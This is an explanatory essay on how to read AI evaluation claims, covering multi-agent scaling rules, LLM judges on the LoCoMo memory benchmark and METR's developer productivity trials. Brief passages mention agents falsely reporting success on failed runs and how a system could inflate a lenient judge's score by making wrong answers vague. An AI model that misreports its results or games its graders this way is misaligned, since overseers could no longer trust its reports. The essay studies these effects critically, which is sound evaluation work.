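| Baseline × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 |
| Error amplification × baseline | 0.022 | 0.030 |

The threshold depends on the interaction between the baseline and the number of agents, which is no longer significant (p = 0.105). The interaction is also not significant at the 0.05 level after Holm's correction for testing 19 coefficients (adjusted p = 0.084). Six clusters are very few for this method, so the p-value of 0.105 is approximate, and it doesn't show that the interaction is absent.

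Kim and colleagues nevertheless call capability saturation, the idea that adding agents helps less as the single agent improves, their most robust finding. They base this on the baseline term, which survives. But that term is positive, which means only that the equation predicts higher success where a single agent does well. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a fifth of the rows are for single agents, whose success rate is the baseline.

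### Why a gain falls as its own baseline rises

Noise alone can make agents look less useful to stronger models. Suppose a model's true single-agent success rate is p and its measured rate is p + e, where e is luck. Suppose also that a team really adds the same amount g for every model, and that u is the luck in the team's score. The measured gain is

$$(p+g+u)-(p+e)=g+u-e.$$

The luck e raises the measured baseline and lowers the measured gain. A line fitted to gains against baselines therefore slopes downward even though the true gain is constant. If the three quantities p, e and u vary independently, the slope is the covariance of gain and baseline divided by the variance of the baseline:

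$$\text{slope}=-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Suppose the models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 tasks and success rates near 50 percent, σₑ is about 11 points and the slope is −121/346, or −0.35. The team's apparent gain would then fall by 3.5 points for every 10-point rise in the baseline. With 100 tasks, σₑ is 5 points and the false slope shrinks to −0.10. If the team really adds nothing, the line crosses zero at the average baseline, so the analysis can produce a threshold where none exists.

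*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It also simulates a study with 18 model-benchmark pairings. When there was no real downward slope, regressing the gain on its own baseline still gave a significant one in 20 percent of cases. Measuring the baseline on other benchmarks reduced that to 7 percent.

The regression by Kim and colleagues predicts success rates instead of gains, but noise can affect it in a similar way. In the single-agent rows, the outcome and the baseline are the same measurement, so they contain the same random error. In the team rows, they share only the model's true ability, so the outcome follows the baseline less closely. That difference can appear in the regression as a negative interaction. Noise probably accounts for only part of the interaction, because most of the original benchmarks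 had 100 tasks, which limits the random error.

It matters more for the validation on the two added benchmarks, where the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. Each prediction used a baseline measured on the same 20 tasks as the gain. The researchers also took the best of the four teams as the team result. If all five systems were equally good, a single agent would come first only about one time in five (ignoring ties), so predicting that some team will win is easy to get right.

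The published scores cover 18 pairings. In all nine with a baseline below 45 percent, the best team beat the single agent, but in three of those nine, the four teams scored lower on average than the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 15 percent alone and 15, 5, 5 and 20 percent in teams. This counts as a success under the rule because one of the four teams solved one more task than the single agent.

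The results for stronger agents are better evidence. In eight of the nine pairings with baselines of 45 percent or more, the single agent matched or beat all four teams. In the ninth, GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the best team was ahead by one task. This pattern would be unlikely if the systems were equally good. Chance could have raised some of these baselines too, but it would have had to do so often.

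### A pre-registered test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi tested the rule on conversations with customers, a setting it had not covered. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, and they also published a dated log of later changes. The benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer, and the score depends mainly on whether the database or the customer's phone ends up in the right state.

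They compared the benchmark's standard agent with a centralised team of three agents built from the same model. An orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent used the tools, and an adviser interpreted the company's policy. For each model and type of company, both systems attempted 50 tasks, three times each. The experiments, including follow-ups, produced about 7,950 conversations.

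The single agent ran without a token limit. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent needed for a conversation at the 75th percentile of length. Of the 16 pairings in the main experiment, 13 passed basic checks that the team's mechanics worked. The team scored lower than the single agent in 12 of these and about the same in the other. In the 12 pairings used for the main analysis, the precision-weighted average change was −28 points (interval −44 to −12).

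| Model and task | Single agent | Team | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, phone company | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone company | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22 |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | +3 |
| GPT-5 mini, phone company | 77.3% | 66.0% | −11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, phone company | 91.3% | 10.7% | −81 |

The rule predicts that the team will do better when the baseline is below 45 percent. Only the first two rows in the experiment have baselines clearly below that, and the team lost on both. Of the 12 pairings clearly above or below the threshold, the rule predicted the direction correctly for 10, all of them above 45 percent. Always guessing that the single agent wins would have been correct for all 12.

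The token limit accounts for much, but not all, of the loss. Averaged over the 13 pairings, the loss was 30.5 points, and 22.4 of them came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for the three weakest pairings, the Gemini team matched the single agent but typically wrote 5.5 times as many tokens. The GPT-5 nano team still trailed by 10 points on the phone company's tasks.

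Yang and Shi also tested whether the gain declines as models get stronger. To avoid the false slope described above, they measured each model's strength by its single-agent scores on the other two types of company. The slope was −0.41, with an interval from −1.51 to +0.68. That range includes a steep decline, no relationship and a rise, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. They had expected to detect much smaller slopes, but their calculation allowed only for chance variation between tasks. The actual variance around the fitted line was 18.6 times what that would produce, because models' performance depended so much on the type of company.

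In one result, with a different model playing the customer, GPT-5 nano's airline team did outscore a single agent, by 10 points. The single agent scored 37.3 percent, so the rule would predict a gain. This was one of many comparisons, and the interval for the gain, 1 to 19 points, was not corrected for multiple testing.

### The validity check that the team failed

The plan also checked whether the team worked as designed. To pass, the database agent had to follow exactly at least 90 percent of the orchestrator's orders to change a record. It did so for 680 of 2,744 orders, or 25 percent, and fell below the threshold in every pairing.

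The cause was the team's design. Only the database agent received the tools' specifications, so the orchestrator had to guess their names and inputs. In 13 percent of orders it named a tool that didn't exist, and in another 19 percent it used the wrong input names. The team corrected those errors, but a further 41 percent of orders ended in a refusal or a diversion. A company building such a team would probably notice the problem and give the orchestrator the specifications too.

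Yang and Shi had committed to fixing a failure of this kind and rerunning the experiment. They built the fix, and in a small trial the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as issued, but they did not rerun the main experiment. They label this a deviation from their plan, and readers can verify it because the plan is public.

A follow-up experiment narrows down the cause of the team's low score but doesn't settle it. One agent did both the planning and the reviewing, under the team's token limit. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the phone company's tasks, it scored 36 percent, compared with 34 percent for the standard agent and 12 percent for the team. Planning and reviewing therefore did not cause the team's low score. But this agent could see the tool specifications and the team's planner could not, so the cause could be either dividing the work or hiding the specifications.

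### How far the rule extends

The researchers later narrowed their claim. In December they described their equation as "the first universal equation for agentic systems". In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". In the abstract, they also apply it in only one direction, writing that more agents are "unlikely to improve performance" beyond the threshold.

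Yang and Shi's results agree with that narrower claim, since the team lost in all ten pairings clearly above 45 percent. The results count against the other half of the rule, that a weak single agent will benefit from a team, but only in customer service and for a centralised team whose planner couldn't see the tools. Yang and Shi tested no independent, decentralised or hybrid teams, and customer service work is hard to divide in advance when the customer reveals the problem bit by bit. The 28-point gain on financial analysis came from work that can be divided, and nothing in the October experiment contradicts it.

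If a single agent already solves most of the tasks, a developer has a fairly good reason not to build a team, but a low score is a weaker reason to build one. The single agents scored about 32 percent on web research, where the best team added 3 points, and about 35 percent on financial analysis, where the best team added 28.

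## Agent-memory companies and scores given by a language model

Yang and Shi could grade a customer-service agent by checking the company's database afterwards. Memory systems, which store facts from past conversations for an assistant to use later, are harder to grade because they answer in free text. Most companies that sell them have a language model mark the answers, and its mistakes affect the score. Two of these companies, Mem0 and Zep, have published scores for Zep on the same benchmark that range from 58 to 95 percent.

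The benchmark, LoCoMo, has ten long conversations between pairs of people and 1,986 questions about them. For the 446 "adversarial" questions, the right response is to recognise that the conversation doesn't contain the answer. Mem0 and Zep both exclude these because the dataset lacks reference answers for them, which leaves 1,540 questions.

### Mem0's 26 percent

In *Mem0* (2025), Chhikara, Khant and colleagues compared their company's product with OpenAI's memory feature, Zep and several other methods. According to Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* (2026), the paper appeared at ECAI 2025, an AI conference.

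| Method | Score | Tokens supplied per question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 72.90 | 26,031 |
| Mem0 with graph memory | 68.44 | 3,616 |
| Mem0 | 66.88 | 1,764 |
| Zep | 65.99 | 3,911 |
| OpenAI | 52.90 | 4,437 |

The headline gain of 26 percent is relative, from OpenAI's score of 52.90 to Mem0's 66.88. The absolute gain is 14 points, and half of it comes from the 321 questions, out of 1,540, about dates and times. Mem0 scored 55.5 percent on these and OpenAI 21.7, which accounts for 7 points of the overall gain (33.8 × 321/1,540). Chhikara and colleagues explain that most of the notes ChatGPT made from the conversations had no timestamps, although they had told it to include them. On the other 1,219 questions, the relative gain was 14 percent.

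Pasting the whole conversation into the prompt, with no memory system, scored higher than either version of Mem0. Mem0's advantages are therefore cost and speed. It used 93 percent fewer tokens, and 95 percent of its answers arrived within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17.1 seconds for the whole conversation. For a company with many users, these savings could easily be worth losing a few points of accuracy.

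The names of the question groups also need checking, because Mem0's open-domain scores of 72.9 in 2025 and 76.0 in 2026 cover different questions. LoCoMo's four remaining groups have 841, 321, 282 and 96 questions, and an overall score should be the average of the group scores weighted by those sizes. The paper's 66.88 matches that average exactly, but only if its "open-domain" group is the one with 841 questions. Mem0's results from April 2026 match it only if "open-domain" is the group with 96.

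### From 84 to 58.44 to 75.14

Zep responded with a blog post, *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, claiming a much higher score for itself. The post no longer shows the original figure, which Atlan (2026), a data-management company that compared the two products, gives as 84 percent. Mem0's co-founder Deshraj Yadav then objected in Zep's GitHub repository that Zep had counted the adversarial questions, and he posted a recalculation that put Zep at 58.44 percent. Zep has since corrected its post, admitting an error in the calculation and giving a score of 75.14 ± 0.17.

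Including the adversarial questions cannot alone explain the 84 percent. A system that gets 75.14 percent of the other 1,540 questions right has 1,157 correct answers. If it also got all 446 adversarial questions right, it would score 1,603 out of 1,986, or 81 percent. Zep may have added correct adversarial answers to the numerator without adding the questions to the denominator, but it didn't describe the error in its correction.

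Zep also criticised how Mem0 had set up Zep's product. It wrote that Mem0 had given both speakers the role of the user and had put timestamps in the message text instead of the field meant for them. These are plausible reasons for a low score, especially on questions about dates. Scores also depend on how much material is retrieved. Mem0's later comparison lists Zep's own published results for six settings, which range from 62 to 83 percent. In that comparison, Mem0 calls the disagreement an "active methodology dispute", recommends reading Zep's criticisms, and doesn't repeat the 58.44 figure.

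Other companies have joined in, including Memori Labs, which sells a competing memory system.

| Source of the figures | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | 66.88, or 68.44 with graph | 65.99 |
| Mem0's recalculation | | 58.44 |
| Zep's corrected post | 68.44, from Mem0's paper | 75.14 |
| Memori Labs | 62.47 | 79.09 |
| Mem0's product comparison | 92.5 | 83 |
| Zep's product comparison | 91.6 | 94.7 |

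Memori Labs put its own system at 81.95 percent, above the other memory systems but again below the whole conversation, which scored 87.52 percent. Each company therefore leads the other memory systems in its own comparison, except in Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026), which lists Zep's 94.7 percent, marked as "claimed", alongside Mem0's 92.5. Mem0 also warns there that the numbers do not come from the same models, judge and retrieval settings.

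Independent evidence on Mem0's original score is mixed. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0 with GPT-4o, and Mem0's group scores average about 65 percent on the 1,540 questions, close to the 66.88 in Mem0's paper. GPT-4o scored about 66 percent when it read the whole conversation. But *ATANT v1.1* (2026) cites three GitHub reports from users who could not reproduce Mem0's published results.

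### How the judge marks an answer

The judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and returns "correct" or "wrong". Its input doesn't include the conversation, so it can't detect a mistake in the reference answer.

Chhikara and colleagues used a language model as the judge because counting shared words, the older method, can reward false answers. "Alice is born in July" shares most of its words with the reference answer "Alice was born in March". But they instructed the judge to "be generous" and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". They required the same date or period only for questions about time. On other questions, a judge that follows the prompt literally will accept a wrong answer if it is on the right topic.

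*Synthius-Mem* (2026), which reports a score of 94.4 percent on LoCoMo for its own system, includes an example of this risk. The question is what setback Melanie faced in October 2023, and the reference answer is that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. The system answered that she had been in a serious car accident on a family trip to the Grand Canyon, which mentions neither an injury nor pottery. The paper presents this as a correct answer that word counting would miss, on the grounds that both answers describe the same injury.

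### Penfield Labs' audit

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4 percent. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the car appears in the conversation only as "this beauty" and, in a picture caption, as a red sports car. Another gives the wrong day for "last Saturday", so a system that works out the date correctly loses the point. In 24 cases, the question or answer mixes up the two speakers.

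Penfield Labs also generated deliberately wrong answers to test GPT-4o-mini, the usual LoCoMo judge, with the prompts that published evaluations use. The judge accepted 62.81 percent of vague answers that had the right topic but none of the details. It accepted only about 11 percent of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date. (The 62.81 can't be a share of exactly 1,540, since 967 gives 62.79 and 968 gives 62.86. A few answers may have dropped out, which would make no practical difference.)

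The auditor, Penfield, also has a commercial interest. It sells paid plans for its own AI-assistant memory product and benefits if buyers distrust its competitors' scores. But it published all 99 errors and its scripts, so others can check them. The error rate also has independent support from *LazyMem* (2026), for which three expert annotators examined 314 LoCoMo questions and found faulty reference answers in 19 (6.1 percent).

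The same annotators reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the judge. They checked 3,768 of its verdicts on answers from 12 methods and overturned 294. The judge had rejected a correct answer in 293 of those and accepted a wrong one in only one. Typical mistakes were rejecting an answer for its wording or for saying "last week" instead of giving the date.

Several differences could explain this. *LazyMem* used a different judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the benchmark's official prompt. *LazyMem*'s annotators also checked answers produced by memory systems, while Penfield Labs wrote answers meant to expose a weakness. Judges can also err in opposite directions on the same questions. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian memory benchmark, one judge was too harsh in 64 percent of its errors that affected the verdict, while another often passed wrong answers.

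### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, one can estimate the true score. Let θ be the share of answers that are really correct, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed score p is then

$$p=\theta t+(1-\theta)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{t-f}.$$

*Catching One in Five* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The table applies it to an observed score of 75 percent, close to Zep's. The 95 percent in the first three rows is an assumption, and the rates in the last row are calculated from the counts in *LazyMem*.

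| Wrong answers | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All specific | 95% | 11% | 76% |
| Half specific, half vague | 95% | 37% | 66% |
| All vague | 95% | 62.8% | 38% |
| As in *LazyMem*'s audit | 88% | 0.1% | 85% |

The same published score could therefore reflect a true accuracy anywhere from 38 to 85 percent, depending on the judge and the kind of mistakes the system makes. The 38 percent figure is an extreme case because it assumes the judge accepts 62.8 percent of all wrong answers, which would give even a system that got everything wrong a score of 62.8. In Mem0's paper, OpenAI scored 52.9 and one simple search method scored 36.8, so the judge must have rejected most of their wrong answers.

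Penfield Labs concluded that score differences smaller than 63 points are "not interpretable", which is also too strong. If the judge accepts the same share of correct answers (t) and the same share of wrong answers (f) for both systems, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f, so a lenient judge makes a real lead look smaller.

The more serious problem is that systems make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose two systems each get half the questions right, but the first gives vague wrong answers and the second gives specific ones. At the rates above, the first scores 79 percent and the second 53. A company could therefore raise its system's score by 26 points just by making its wrong answers vague.

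For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for every system without justification. In *LazyMem*'s data, the judge gave a system called NanoMemory 68 percent and LightMem 47 percent, a gap of 21 points. The annotators' corrections narrowed the gap to 14 points, because the judge had rejected far more of LightMem's correct answers than of NanoMemory's. Applying the average error rates to both systems would have widened the gap to 24 points instead of narrowing it.

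### Scores above 93.6 percent

With 99 faulty reference answers, a system that answers every question correctly should score about 93.6 percent. Zep reports 94.7 percent, and Mem0's leaderboard lists claims of 96.1 percent for two other systems, ZeroMemory and ByteRover (ByteRover has also published 92.2 percent). Zep's score is equivalent to about 1,458 answers marked correct, but only 1,441 questions have sound reference answers, so at least 17 of those marks must come from questions with faulty ones. For a score of 96.1 percent, at least 39 must.

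Scores this high are possible without cheating. A judge that accepts 62.8 percent of mismatched answers would pass about 62 of the 99 faulty questions, so a perfect system would score 97.6 percent. A system can also make the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference answer. But scores this high are weak evidence of which memory is better. Zep's lead over Mem0, which scored 92.5 percent, is 34 questions, about a third of the number with faulty reference answers.

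A perfect score can also come from a test that no longer requires memory. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) examines MemPalace, a memory system whose developers claimed a score of 100 percent on the LoCoMo benchmark. They let it retrieve 50 items per question, effectively the whole conversation. When limited to ten items, it found the right evidence 60.3 percent of the time, or 88.9 percent when a language model re-sorted the results. This is a problem of measurement validity, like Google's error figure.

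### Agreement with people, especially on agents

Judging an agent's run is usually harder than comparing two short answers, because the judge has to follow many steps. With clear criteria, it can still work well. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, an LLM judge and human annotators agreed on the success of 97 out of 100 runs. Other results are weaker:

- *iOSWorld* (2026) compared two automated judges with people on phone tasks. One made 79 errors in the agent's favour and 69 against it, which nearly cancel out. The other made 188 in the agent's favour and gave an average score of 0.83, where people gave 0.70.
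- In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), GPT-5 and a human classified how 200 failed runs ended, for instance whether the agent had falsely reported success. They agreed on 83.5 percent.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled 931 runs as successes or failures, and pairs of them agreed 88.4 percent of the time before discussing their differences.

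High agreement can also be misleading when most answers belong to one category. If 90 percent of runs succeed, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two LLM judges agreed 80 percent of the time on whether faulty reasoning had caused a failure. Their kappa was only 0.17, because chance alone would have produced about 76 percent agreement.

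The size of the validation also matters. *EverMemOS* (2026) claims "human-level reliability" for GPT-4o-mini as a judge, based on 25 LoCoMo answers, with an accuracy of 98.4 percent and a kappa of 0.891. Five people judged each answer, and the accuracy matches 123 out of 125 judgments but no count out of 25. The kappa then fits if GPT-4o-mini marked two of the 25 answers as wrong. Two wrong answers are far too few to measure how often a judge accepts wrong answers.

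Swapping the judge is an easy way to check a result. *EvalMem* (2026) did this for seven systems on LoCoMo, and the average score moved by at most 0.6 points with no change in the ranking. The score of Hebb Mind, another memory system, fell from 77.9 to 73.8 when a strict judge replaced a lenient one. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) had agents search the medical literature. Two judges agreed on 94 percent of decisions, but the rankings still changed, mostly because the judges disagreed about one heavily weighted penalty.

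Two judges can share a weakness, so it also helps to test them on answers known to be wrong. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed memory benchmark that draws on the LoCoMo audit, requires a judge to reject at least 95 percent of plausible wrong answers. It also reports the rejection rate for each type of error, because a judge that accepts many wrong answers of one type could still have a high average.

### What ± 0.17 describes

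Chhikara and colleagues ran each method ten times on all the questions, and the ± in their tables is one standard deviation of the ten scores. Zep doesn't define its ± 0.17, but it probably means the same thing. On 1,540 questions, 0.17 points is fewer than three questions, so the system gets nearly the same score each time it is run on the same questions.

A buyer cares about other questions, from other conversations. If the 1,540 questions were a simple random sample, the 95 percent interval for a score of 75 percent would be

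$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{1540}}\approx\pm 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. Correcting for the judge's errors widens this interval, since the correction divides by t − f. With the error rates for vague answers, ± 2.2 becomes ± 6.8, even before allowing for uncertainty in the rates themselves.

Even if Mem0 had set up Zep perfectly, its paper would not have shown that Mem0 was more accurate. Mem0 originally scored 66.88 ± 0.15 and Zep 65.99 ± 0.16, which makes the gap look like more than five standard deviations, but the lead is only 14 questions. Mem0 was ahead by about 45 questions across three of the question groups and Zep by about 31 in the fourth, so there were at least 76 questions that only one system got right. In a paired test, the standard error of the lead is the square root of that number, or about 8.7 questions, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. The p-value would be higher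 if the two systems disagreed on more questions.

The lead over OpenAI is much less likely to be due to chance. It is 215 questions, and its standard error would be at most 39 even if the two systems had disagreed on all 1,540.

Repeated runs can also add no information. *ZenBrain* (2026) reports three retrieval runs per memory system, each labelled with a different random seed. The software never used the seeds, so two of the four systems retrieved identical lists in all three runs.

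### Ten conversations

The ± 2.2 is still too narrow because the 1,540 questions come from only ten conversations, so they are clustered, like the results in Google's study. A memory system that mixes up the speakers in one conversation may get several questions about that conversation wrong.

Suppose each conversation has m questions, and let ρ be the correlation between the results on two questions from the same conversation. The variance of the overall score is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

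$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Here m averages 154, so even a tiny correlation matters. The factor is 2.5 if ρ is 0.01 and 8.7 if ρ is 0.05, which widens the interval to ±3.4 and ±6.4 points respectively.

Gumus handles a similar problem by treating questions drawn from the same medical review as one cluster. On LoCoMo, a company could treat each of the ten conversations as a cluster and publish a separate score for each. The 95 percent interval would be the average of those scores plus or minus about 2.26 times their standard deviation divided by √10. The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because ten scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 5 points, the interval would be ± 3.6 points. Narrowing it much further would take more conversations, because adding questions about the same ten would help little.

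## METR's study of 16 developers and the productivity claims around it

The cases so far tested AI systems on their own, but employers more often want to know how much faster people work with AI. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran an experiment on this in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR stated the limits of this result plainly, but many people repeated it as a general fact about AI. Some were still doing so in mid-2026, months after METR had reported that the result probably no longer held.

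### How the trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, split where possible into pieces of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

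| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

Becker and colleagues calculated the effect with logarithms, which turn percentage changes into sums. Their model for the time T that a task takes is

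$$\log T=\alpha+\beta A+\delta\log F+\varepsilon.$$

A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast for the task without AI, and ε is everything else. The effect of AI on time is then e^β − 1. Working back from the published interval, β is about 0.174 with a standard error of 0.079:

$$e^{0.174}-1\approx0.19,\qquad e^{0.174\pm1.96\times0.079}-1\approx0.02\ \text{to}\ 0.39.$$

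The p-value is about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the slowdown but not a far-fetched one.

### What randomising the tasks achieves

If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have saved it for tedious or hard tasks, and completion times would have reflected that choice as well as the effect of AI. With random assignment, task difficulty and developer skill affect both groups of tasks equally on average. That leaves only AI and chance to explain a difference in times, and the confidence interval accounts for chance. The study's 246 tasks can therefore support a causal claim, which a survey of thousands of AI users and non-users can't.

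Randomising tasks also gives a more precise answer than randomising people. Suppose METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, and that developers' typical task times had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale (a factor of about 1.65). Those differences alone would produce a standard error of

$$0.5\sqrt{\tfrac18+\tfrac18}=0.25,$$

and the interval around 19 percent would run from −27 to +94 percent. When every developer works under both conditions, stable differences between people largely cancel. In METR's data, the forecasts had already accounted for most of them.

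The coin toss balances the two groups only on average, and by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly bigger. The developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the others 106. The tasks with AI allowed took 34 percent longer on average, but dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to adjust for task size reduces the difference to about 22 percent. The regression makes a similar adjustment task by task and gives 19 percent.

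The developers defined their tasks before those tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so extra output of little value could not inflate the result. With AI, they wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast work, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Measuring productivity in lines of code might have shown a gain from the same work.

The developers logged their own hours, which could have introduced a bias, so Becker and colleagues checked the logs against screen recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 24 percent by the logs and 25 percent by the recordings. The recordings also showed developers using AI in three of 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed. The developers necessarily knew which tasks allowed AI, and several said the experiment had sometimes led them to use it more than was productive.

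### What 16 developers can't show

METR's sample is 246 tasks for judging whether AI slowed these developers down on these tasks, but only 16 people for judging whether it slows developers in general. Eight of them supplied two thirds of the tasks, and one completed only two. METR estimates that 12 of the 16 developers (75 percent) were slower with AI. Even if they had been a random sample of experienced open-source developers, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share slowed down would run from 51 to 90 percent. In fact, they were volunteers whom METR found through its professional networks and by approaching active contributors.

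The projects were also unusual, averaging 1.1 million lines of code and holding new contributions to strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the size of the projects. Their results are therefore consistent with AI saving a lot of time in a small new project or in code the programmer has never seen. They published a table of claims the study does not support, including that AI fails to speed up most developers and that it would fail to speed up these same developers in the near future.

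The subgroup results rested on much weaker evidence than the main result. For instance, the paper's group of developers with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor contained only one person. The paper showed a speedup of about 25 percent for this group, which suggested that practice might remove the slowdown. A second developer later told METR about a mistake in their reported experience and turned out to belong in the group too. Including their tasks moved the estimate to roughly zero.

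### Believed time and measured time

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took these developers 119 minutes with it, and they believed it had taken about 80. They could generally tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they never see the difference they are estimating. Sixty-nine percent kept using Cursor after the study, and some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

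METR considered the developers' misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown. The lower end of the interval is only 2 points from zero but 22 points from the developers' own estimate. *Notes on Scientific Communication at METR* (METR, 2025) describes a debate over whether the main chart's title should say that AI slowed developers down or only that they overestimated their speedup. METR chose the slowdown because it had measured the effect, and playing it down would have meant trusting its own view of AI over its data. METR also had reason to want a different result, since it had recently published evidence that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

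### A Copilot trial and data from 718 companies

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), an older trial, is often quoted as evidence that AI speeds programmers up. It asked programmers to build an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types, finished about 56 percent faster than those without it. Some of the paper's authors worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot. The design still deserves credit because everyone had the same task and automated tests determined when it was complete. Becker and colleagues object that a basic HTTP server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of code in the model's training data.

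Neither trial shows what happens to a whole company. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar meetings, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes over the same period at firms that had not. For example, if output rose by 30 percent at the adopters and 10 percent at the others, this method would attribute 20 percentage points of the increase to AI. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Random assignment would have ensured this on average, but the assumption may not hold here because the firms chose when to adopt AI.

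| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One set task, written from scratch | 246 real tasks in large projects | All recorded software work |
| People | Programmers new to the code | 16 experienced contributors | Staff of 718 firms |
| Outcome | Time to finish | Time to finish, including changes after review | Coding activity, code review, software output and employment |
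| Result | 56% faster | 19% more time | More coding, with a smaller effect on output |
| Interest | GitHub sells the tool | Nonprofit, result at odds with its earlier work | University researchers, data from an analytics company |

The analytics company, Jellyfish, checked the manuscript only for confidential information, and the researchers' funding came from elsewhere.

Chen and Stratton found that coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but only part of the gains reached output. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* similarly reports that developers with AI write much more code but release less new software than that increase would suggest.

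A large gain in coding speed can shrink by the time a feature is released. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, including 40 of coding and 20 of review. If AI halves the coding time but review grows to 30 hours, the total is 90 hours, a saving of only 10 percent. METR's trial didn't count the reviewer's time. It did count the developer's own time on changes after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

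### Developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with the same coin-toss design, using 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results from more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | 95 percent interval |
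|---|---|---|
| 16 original, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined change of about −6 percent, with an interval from −16 to +5, so the experiment doesn't establish a speedup. The evidence for a change between the original experiment and the later one is somewhat better. On the log scale, the returning developers' estimate is 0.37 below the original one, with a standard error of about 0.16, which gives a p-value of 0.02. The calculation is rough because it treats the two experiments as independent and six of the original 16 developers did not return.

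METR regards even these estimates as unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

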